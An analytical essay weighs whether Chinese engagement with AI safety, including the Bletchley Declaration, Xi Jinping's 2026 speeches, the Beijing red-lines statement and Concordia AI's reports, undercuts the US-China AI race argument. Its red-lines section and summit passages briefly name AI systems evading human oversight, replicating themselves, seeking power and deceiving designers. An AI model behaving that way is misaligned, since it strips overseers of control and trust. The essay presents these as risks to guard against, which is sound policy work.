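# Chinese Engagement with AI Safety as Evidence Against the AI Race Argument

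## The race argument and what could count against it

The AI race argument is the claim that the United States cannot slow down or regulate its AI industry because China would not do the same. American politicians, investors and technology executives have used it to oppose safety rules, antitrust action and privacy law. Critics point to Chinese engagement with AI safety. The Chinese government has signed an international declaration on AI risk, Xi Jinping has spoken about the dangers, and Chinese scientists have endorsed proposed limits on what AI systems may do. How much this evidence counts against the argument depends on which step it challenges.

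In the race framing, AI development is a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. Race advocates accept this framing and use it to argue for policies such as fewer rules at home or tighter limits on chip exports. Race skeptics, whether or not they trust Beijing, think the framing is false, exaggerated or self-fulfilling. The finish line is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Some writers set it later, at superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability.

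The race argument predates ChatGPT. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing a race to that year. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. A photographer captured his notes for the hearing, which included the words "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, describes the episode in *US-China AI Race* (2023) and points out that by 2023 Beijing had toughened antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, and built up a body of data protection law. So an early form of the claim that China does not regulate was wrong, but it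 concerned social media platforms and personal data, and China's conduct in those areas is not enough to infer its conduct on AGI.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Race advocates seldom set the argument out in full. Written as premises, it runs:

1. China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first.
2. China will not restrain itself for the sake of safety, either alone or by agreement.
3. American restraint would therefore hand China the lead.
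4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of going fast.

So the United States should not slow down or regulate.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed premise 1. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a Pentagon priority rating for the supplies such a project would need. They set a very high bar for AGI, which they defined as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). The journalist Garrison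 Lovely objected in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission's report offered no evidence for this.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful version of the claim in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner granted that American laboratories were well ahead and that China had not yet made a comparable bet, but predicted that once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", it would build power plants and data centers faster than the United States can and steal the algorithms it lacks. Evidence that China is not racing today weakens this forecast much less than it weakens Helberg's remark, which is about the present and can be checked against budgets and computing capacity.

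On premise 2, Aschenbrenner argues that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful" because any signatory could break out of it with a secret crash program. This argument does not depend on Chinese bad faith. Any government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, so it will be tempted to cheat. Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which held because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating.

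Most of the lobbying has concerned premise 3. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". David Sacks, who served as the White House's "AI czar", later said that overregulation could make the country lose a lead of six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. With this estimate, premise 3 can be assessed by comparing how many weeks a given rule would delay American companies with the length of their lead. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, argued that the effect of safety rules is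 "so small that even the sign is uncertain".

Premise 4 is a comparison, and race advocates accept it despite holding opposite views of how dangerous AI is. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error" and names Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of all. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm that later fought SB 1047, borrowed his strategy from Ronald Reagan, "We win, they lose." A reader who agrees that AI poses no such threat can easily accept premise 4, because there is very little to weigh against the risk of Chinese dominance. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects extreme danger in the transition to superintelligence and thinks developers may have to stop for six months in the middle of it. A two-year lead would leave room for that pause but a two-month lead would not, which is a large part of why Aschenbrenner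 wants the United States to be far ahead.

The hardest case for premise 4 is loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop. Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners behind the AGI recommendation, about this risk. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but answered mainly with a preference: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." His preference about who should control the system doesn't address what happens if no one does.

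### Three different races

People who say "race" may mean any of three contests, and someone can believe in one without believing in the others.

Advocates of the race to AGI think that whoever gets there first will gain an advantage that rivals cannot undo, and this idea shaped the Biden administration's chip policy. Several of President Trump's advisers have rejected it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology, Transformer reported. The contest Sacks describes is about diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy at home and abroad. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is mostly about this contest. Its opening line declares a "race to achieve global dominance", and its measures are meant to get American products widely adopted, including by reducing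 regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws.

Diffusion is also where Chinese companies have made their most visible gains in the United States. In a November 2026 joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a partner committee found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were already widely used across the American economy. Buyers like that the models are cheap, customizable and close to the best in performance. The chairmen compared them to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid to remove.

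The third contest is for military advantage, which does not require AGI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country quickest to build new technology into its war-fighting wins. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Aschenbrenner treats this contest and the race to AGI as the same, though someone who expects slower progress has no reason to. He does so because he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War.

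Premise 1 is only about AGI, so an advocate who cites the popularity of cheap Chinese models as proof of a race to AGI is using evidence about a different kind of competition. Race skeptics can also confuse the two. A Chinese plan that puts factories and hospitals ahead of AGI is good evidence against premise 1, but it is compatible with a determined effort to win markets or modernize an army. Safety engagement matters most in the race to AGI, where both governments would suffer from a loss of control, and much less in competition for market share.

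### Deregulate at home, or restrict chips

Someone who accepts that China is a dangerous competitor still has to choose between two quite different policies, deregulating AI at home and restricting chip exports. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed a coordinated slowdown, and President Trump responded by defending minimal regulation, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Supporting deregulation does not require supporting strict export controls. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which wants to sell those chips, calls export controls misguided.

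Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds nearly the opposite combination of views. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. In a September 2026 essay he urged the industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. China's commerce ministry objected, as *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. A second essay added domestic law to these proposals. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a statutory "speed limit" on using AI to build the next AI, and Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally.

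On 6 December 2026, Amodei opposed any pause by the United States alone and put the chances of China joining a global one at "very low", adding "but we should try", as AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, noted that outsiders would also have to be able to verify the freeze. Amodei therefore nearly grants premise 2 but still favors regulation, because he rejects the step from it to premise 3. If chip controls lengthen the American lead, the United States can use part of it for safety work. A 14-day wait takes up less than a tenth of a six-month lead, though waits at every new model would add up.

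This position makes the Chinese evidence harder to interpret, because the people asking Beijing for restraint also want to keep China behind. If China refuses on those terms, its refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that bound both sides equally.

### Where safety engagement bears on the argument

Chinese engagement with AI safety bears directly on premise 2. If Chinese authorities already restrict their own developers, or would sign and keep an agreement, the premise is false as it stands. But the premise has two versions. The cruder one holds that China's leaders do not care about AI risk, and sincere statements of concern are enough to refute it. Aschenbrenner's version assumes they will care and race anyway, so concern is weak evidence against it. Evidence against this version would have to show restraint that requires a sacrifice, or an agreement each side could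 verify.

It also matters who "China" refers to. A professor in Beijing, a company such as Alibaba and the Party leadership can hold different views, and only some of them can stop a training run.

Chinese engagement with AI safety bears indirectly on premise 1. Leaders who fear losing control of AI have one less reason to rush to build it, but they can still do so, as shown by the American executives who warn about AGI while building it. Spending, computing capacity and industrial plans are better evidence of whether China is racing. Weakening premise 2 would also weaken premise 3, because a slowdown that both countries observe would not give either one the lead.

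Evidence of Chinese caution hardly affects premise 4. Andreessen complains that Beijing sees AI as a tool of "authoritarian population control", and Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that no revolt could remove. A surveillance system can pass every safety test and still do what they fear. At most, the evidence suggests that a Chinese lead would be less likely to end in an accident.

Economists distinguish cheap talk, a statement that an insincere speaker loses nothing by making, from a costly signal, an act that an insincere actor would lose a lot by taking. A speech about the dangers of AI is usually cheap talk. Holding back a profitable model until it passes a safety test is a costly signal, and so is letting foreign inspectors into a data center. Cheap talk can still be useful because it can give officials and scientists cover to push for more, but a race advocate can accept all of it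 and still hold premise 2.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Much of the evidence is in Chinese, and its central term, *anquan* (安全), covers both "safety" (preventing harm from AI) and "security" (protecting systems, data or the state). For example, 加强人工智能安全监管 can be correctly translated as either "strengthen supervision of AI safety" or "strengthen supervision of AI security". The first suggests regulators who check whether a model could escape its operators' control or help someone make a pathogen, while the second suggests regulators who guard against data leaks, foreign hackers and content that threatens the Party.

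A race skeptic who always translates the word as "safety" will therefore overestimate the concern about AI risk, while a race advocate who always translates it as "security" will underestimate it. To choose between the translations, readers need the surrounding text, especially the specific harms a document lists and the tests it requires.

### The four bodies of evidence

The evidence comes from different levels of contact, which diplomats number. Track 1 dialogue is between governments, Track 1.5 brings officials and private experts together, and Track 2 involves private experts only. Four bodies of evidence recur in the debate:

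- The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed with the United States and other governments at a British summit in November 2023, addresses the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models together with narrower models that have dangerous abilities.
- Xi Jinping's statements on AI risk show what China's top leader is willing to say about the subject in public.
- The Beijing statement of March 2024, a product of Track 2 dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes red lines, behaviors or capabilities that an AI system must never show.
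- The "State of AI Safety in China" reports by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, track what Chinese researchers, companies and regulators do about AI risk.

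## What the Chinese government has signed and said

China signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, together with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They singled out risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and also mentioned unintended problems of control, a diplomatic phrase for loss of control. Since then, it has been inaccurate to claim that Beijing denies the risk.

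The signatories made modest promises. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network, meet again, and develop their own policies, which could differ according to national circumstances and law. The declaration sets no deadlines or limits on training or releasing models, and it requires no inspections, so a government could keep every promise in it while racing to develop AI as fast as it can.

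Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who led the Chinese delegation, told the opening session that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. He also called for sharing more knowledge and releasing AI technology under open-source terms. Most major Chinese statements since then have paired concern about risk with this demand for access.

### Summits after Bletchley

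China was not part of the more concrete agreement at Bletchley. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, described the group as like-minded governments. Britain chose who attended that session, so China's absence is poor evidence that it refused to take part.

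The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, is harder for skeptics of the race argument to explain. Ministers from the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States, agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Their examples included help with making chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. China sent a delegation but did not sign. The text was no more binding than the Bletchley declaration, but it came closer to defining when a developer should stop.

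In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI along with about 60 other governments and international bodies, while the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The Paris statement focused far more on access, openness and energy use than on catastrophic risk, so it committed China to even less than the Bletchley declaration had. But by then the American government was no longer offering the kind of agreement that China had declined in Seoul.

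The two governments have found it easier to support each other at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding or covers military uses.

### Xi's wording before 2026

Two weeks before Bletchley, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. It calls for testing AI systems by level of risk and ensuring that AI always remains under human control. It also opposes forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, and using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier. The initiative was a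 set of proposals to other countries, with no signatories and no means of enforcement.

In July 2024, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a list of reforms for the following five years. It includes a commitment to set up oversight systems for AI *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. The official English translation uses "safety", and the context partly supports that choice, because the clause comes in a passage on public safety, after workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosecurity. But the same sentence also mentions cybersecurity, and the decision does not list the harms it is meant to cover. Because a plenum decision instructs China's own bureaucracy, it is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech to foreigners.

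Xi made his most specific promise on AI to an American president in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their public accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. In September 2024, at a summit in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a broader set of principles on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported.

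Both sides gave up little by agreeing to the Lima understanding. Neither leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, and the understanding had no provision for checking compliance. It also did not cover conventional weapons, or AI systems that advise the people deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. But it shows that Beijing will accept a narrow rule on AI when Washington accepts the same one.

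In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI, a closed lecture at which Xi also spoke. According to the summary state media published afterward, Xi described AI's risks as unprecedented and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable". He also told officials to mobilize the whole country's resources to master advanced chips and basic software. Both advocates and skeptics of the race argument can therefore quote him in support. Xi evidently saw no conflict between the two instructions, much as Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of the race argument would predict.

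Another study session, in January 2026, covered future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi used the session to raise the danger of losing control, though not about AI in particular.

### The Shanghai speech of July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave the keynote address. Until then, outsiders knew his fullest remarks on AI only from summaries of Politburo sessions. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy, asked several specialists to interpret the speech.

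China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the English readout, or official summary, as *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The second of its four main points is about risk. Xi asks countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, to prevent malicious use, and to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Little of this is new, since the phrase about human control is almost the same as in the 2023 initiative and the list of systems repeats the one from April 2025.

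Arcesati points out that the Chinese text of Xi's speech explicitly mentions *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", and that this is his first known use of the term specifically about AI. The English readout has no equivalent phrase, but it is much shorter than the speech, so the phrase may simply have been left out for length.

The difference matters because "control" can mean several things in Chinese AI policy. Arcesati notes that "controllability" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A government that wants AI "under human control" might therefore mean that the Party should supervise it, or that no foreign supplier should be able to switch it off. "Loss of control" is harder to read that way, and Arcesati takes it to mean AI systems going wrong.

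Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks, which arise within the technology itself, from "secondary" ones, which follow from how people use it (内生和衍生风险). The first category could include flaws in a model's design. Arcesati thinks this hints that Xi may be worried about unpredictable behavior, but she finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the international safety community's concern with alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers intended. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggests a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment and power in a society full of AI. That might mean limits on replacing human officials or workers, but not necessarily on how capable models become.

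Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, says Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their speeches or mention it briefly among other governance topics. Xi, she says, gave it a prominent place in his Shanghai speech and had discussed it at more length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu calls this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", but says it remains to be seen whether action will follow.

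If Xi was sincere, the Shanghai speech refutes the cruder version of premise 2. It weakens Aschenbrenner's version much less, because Xi did not offer to delay a model, cap its abilities or let anyone inspect a Chinese laboratory.

### Open source, export controls and a new organization

Xi also spoke about growth in Shanghai. In his first point, he encouraged open source, collaboration and the use of AI throughout the economy. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, found this notable because others had speculated that Chinese companies would soon stop publishing their best models, partly because of training costs and partly because of the danger. Schaefer expects stricter rules on what the companies can release, but reads the speech as a sign that China is not ready to give up open source. Open source is hard to reconcile with the promise of permanent human control, because a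 developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them.

Xi also said that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese officials often use this phrase about American export controls. Xi used it in the same passage that mentions loss of control, which suggests that Beijing regards access to chips as part of any discussion of AI safety. If so, Dario Amodei's combination of a joint slowdown and tighter chip controls would be very hard for China to accept, however dangerous its leaders think AI is.

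The conference's main institutional result was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the previous year's conference. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, among them Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, 12 Asian countries and 10 African ones.

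Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the needs of developing countries. He offered them 5,000 places on training programs over five years, cooperation centers with six regional groups and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These could help the recipients, but they are aid and trade promotion and would not restrain anyone building frontier AI. Schaefer describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw poorer countries toward Chinese technology, and wants to see a broader membership before concluding that it has real traction. Race advocates can cite the organization as proof of competition, but that competition is over diffusion and influence and has little bearing on premise 1.

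### Geneva to Washington

Commitments between the United States and China bear more directly on the race argument, because these two governments would have to restrain each other. They held their first Track 1 talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The American side complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

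Contact between the two countries' leaders resumed under Donald Trump, who met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. By July, officials were preparing for the administration's first government-level AI talks, according to Vaid. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the leaders' May and September meetings.

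The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* records that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", wording that does not rule out the Geneva meeting as an earlier AI dialogue. Assigning AI to two economic officials gave it regular high-level attention, but also tied it to a trade truce that, according to Ng, expires on 10 January 2027.

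Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Their accounts differ slightly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI. The announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses only "artificial intelligence". Both accounts promise talks on risks and benefits, with another round in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement as light on details.

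An incident channel would be useful even to governments that intend to race. If an AI system built in one country started attacking networks in the other, a prompt warning could keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But the two governments did not say publicly which incidents would require a warning, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

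Two days after the announcement, a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether Beijing was giving up its broad, multilateral approach to AI governance for a narrower American one. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). So China had accepted a bilateral mechanism without agreeing that the two countries should set the rules for everyone else.

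Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, gave more detail in a commentary republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People involved in the talks on the Chinese side had told the account that time was very short in September, so specific problems would have to wait until November. The commentary proposed that the two countries first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what to do if a government failed to report. Penalties for failing to report would make the channel considerably stronger than anything either government has announced. State media rarely publish such ideas against the government's wishes, so although the commentary is not an offer, American negotiators could have asked He Lifeng whether he supported them.

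### The November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing. A week after the speech, the governments still had not announced a date for the round, according to EconoTimes.

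Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's "security risks" and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The account does not mention a round of the AI dialogue.

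The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human taking part (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to military force in general. Both governments' accounts included the Lima wording, but Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention military decisions. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, the only source for it is one American official's description, which doesn't define "major" or human involvement.

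The American side also sent mixed signals. That week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI while Xi urged coordination on safety. In September, after agreeing to the alert system, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

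Premise 2 is difficult to test because neither government appears to have publicly offered the other a binding limit on frontier AI, so there is no Chinese refusal or acceptance of one to examine. China's decision not to sign in Seoul is the nearest thing to a refusal, but that text was voluntary, and the American government has since lost interest in such agreements.

There appears to be no public announcement that the November round took place. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. The two sides may have met quietly, or counted the leaders' conversation as the round, but neither has published a definition of an incident, a testing arrangement or any other result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

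## What Chinese scientists, companies and regulators have done

The two governments have no binding agreement, so the main evidence on premise 2 is what people in China have done on their own. The best-known English-language record of this is Concordia AI's "State of AI Safety in China" series. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference profile of Concordia AI's founder, calls the organization a "Beijing-based social enterprise".

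Concordia also takes part in the field it describes. It advises companies, hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference and has written a risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that its staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026. In the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng recalled that influential voices in 2023 had argued that China did not care about AI risks, which raised the question of how much it does care. Concordia's work depends on dialogue between China and the West, which gives it a reason to find that dialogue worthwhile, so its unflattering findings deserve particular attention.

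Concordia compiles the reports from public material such as regulations, technical standards, research papers, speeches and corporate statements, so they can miss safety work that companies keep private.

The first edition came out in October 2023, and Tse shared it with other attendees at the Bletchley summit. Race skeptics cite its more encouraging findings. At least 13 notable Chinese laboratories had published safety research in the previous year, and several leading experts had signed international open letters about extreme risks. The government had an algorithm registry and security reviews that it could adapt to frontier AI. Skeptics less often mention that these tools were, in Concordia's words, "currently not used to mitigate frontier AI risks", or that laboratories had mostly taken a "passive approach" to governing themselves. The tests that companies disclosed mainly checked for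 false or toxic answers, not dangerous abilities.

### Counting safety papers

Concordia tried to measure how much AI safety research China produces for the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It counted papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. The count covered only safety work on frontier models, mainly large models and AI for scientific research, and left out work on smaller models. It averaged nearly 15 papers a month in the last six months, up from 6 a month in the preceding seven.

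To find the groups behind the papers, they looked at the last two or three names on each one, which usually belong to the senior researchers who guided the work. A group qualified if at least one member was listed in those positions on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities. The October 2023 list had 13, but the requirement was less strict then.

Concordia did not compare its count with all Chinese AI papers, or with American safety papers chosen by the same rule, so the count cannot show whether safety's share of Chinese research grew or how China compared with the United States. Some of the increase may also come from the inclusion rule, because a safety researcher who switched from small models to large ones after ChatGPT would enter the dataset without doing any more safety work.

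Whether some of the 11 groups count as Chinese is also debatable. One is Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and researchers based in the United States did the relevant safety work at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Alignment was the most common topic, and a company racing its competitors would want much of that work anyway because it makes chatbots follow instructions better.

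Later counts were higher. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024, counted 24 key groups and an average of 18 papers a month. Output had been steady throughout that year, and Concordia thought interest might have leveled off, but its July 2025 edition reported that monthly output had more than doubled in a year. The July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Of the 28 key groups in that edition, 20 were at universities rather than at the companies that decide when to release a model.

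### The Beijing red lines

The signatories of the Beijing statement asked for limits on AI development itself. The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, 24 experts signed the statement. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have each won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, were among them. Other signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University; the leaders of BAAI; and some British government officials. Two signatories came from industry, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Li Hang of ByteDance. Neither had previously expressed major concern about frontier risks.

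In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five red lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should copy or improve itself, or build a system as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and help.
- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no AI system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
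- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, an attack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines.

The signatories also described how to enforce the lines. Governments would register training runs above a certain size, developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross a line, and countries that failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

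None of this binds the Chinese state, because the meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, Fu Ying had left office, and the text has no binding requirements. The British officials' signatures did not make it British policy either. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The account does not name the officials or record any promise from them. Some signatories asked for less when they spoke alone. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, for example, argued later that month for spending at least 10 or 15 percent of research budgets on safety.

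The dialogues continued in Venice in September 2024, where participants called for safety frameworks at frontier developers and global funding for safety research. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it, and governments to agree on red lines that others could verify. In his version of premise 2, Leopold Aschenbrenner says a treaty would lack verification, which scientists can recommend but not put in place.

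Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the statement, now has plans that may conflict with the first red line, which limits AI systems that improve themselves. In November, jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that the company wants its next model to be "fully self-training". This might stay within the statement's wording if people approve and supervise each step. It is still an odd ambition for a company whose chief executive endorsed that limit, though American laboratories are working toward the same thing.

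### Company promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign voluntary commitments for frontier developers. Signatories agreed to define the level of risk they would not accept and to plan what they would do if a model reached it. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, signed a domestic equivalent. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found much in common between the two texts, including promises to search models for severe threats and to be open about the models' capabilities. But the Chinese text has no red lines and puts more weight on protecting data and infrastructure.

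Singer thinks the domestic pledge matters partly because of who organized it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. An earlier pledge from the same alliance became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In July 2025 companies renewed the commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was not among them. The article also described worldwide compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy and found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists 12 companies that have published the kind of policy the Seoul signatories promised.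 The list includes a South Korean company and an Emirati one, but no Chinese companies.

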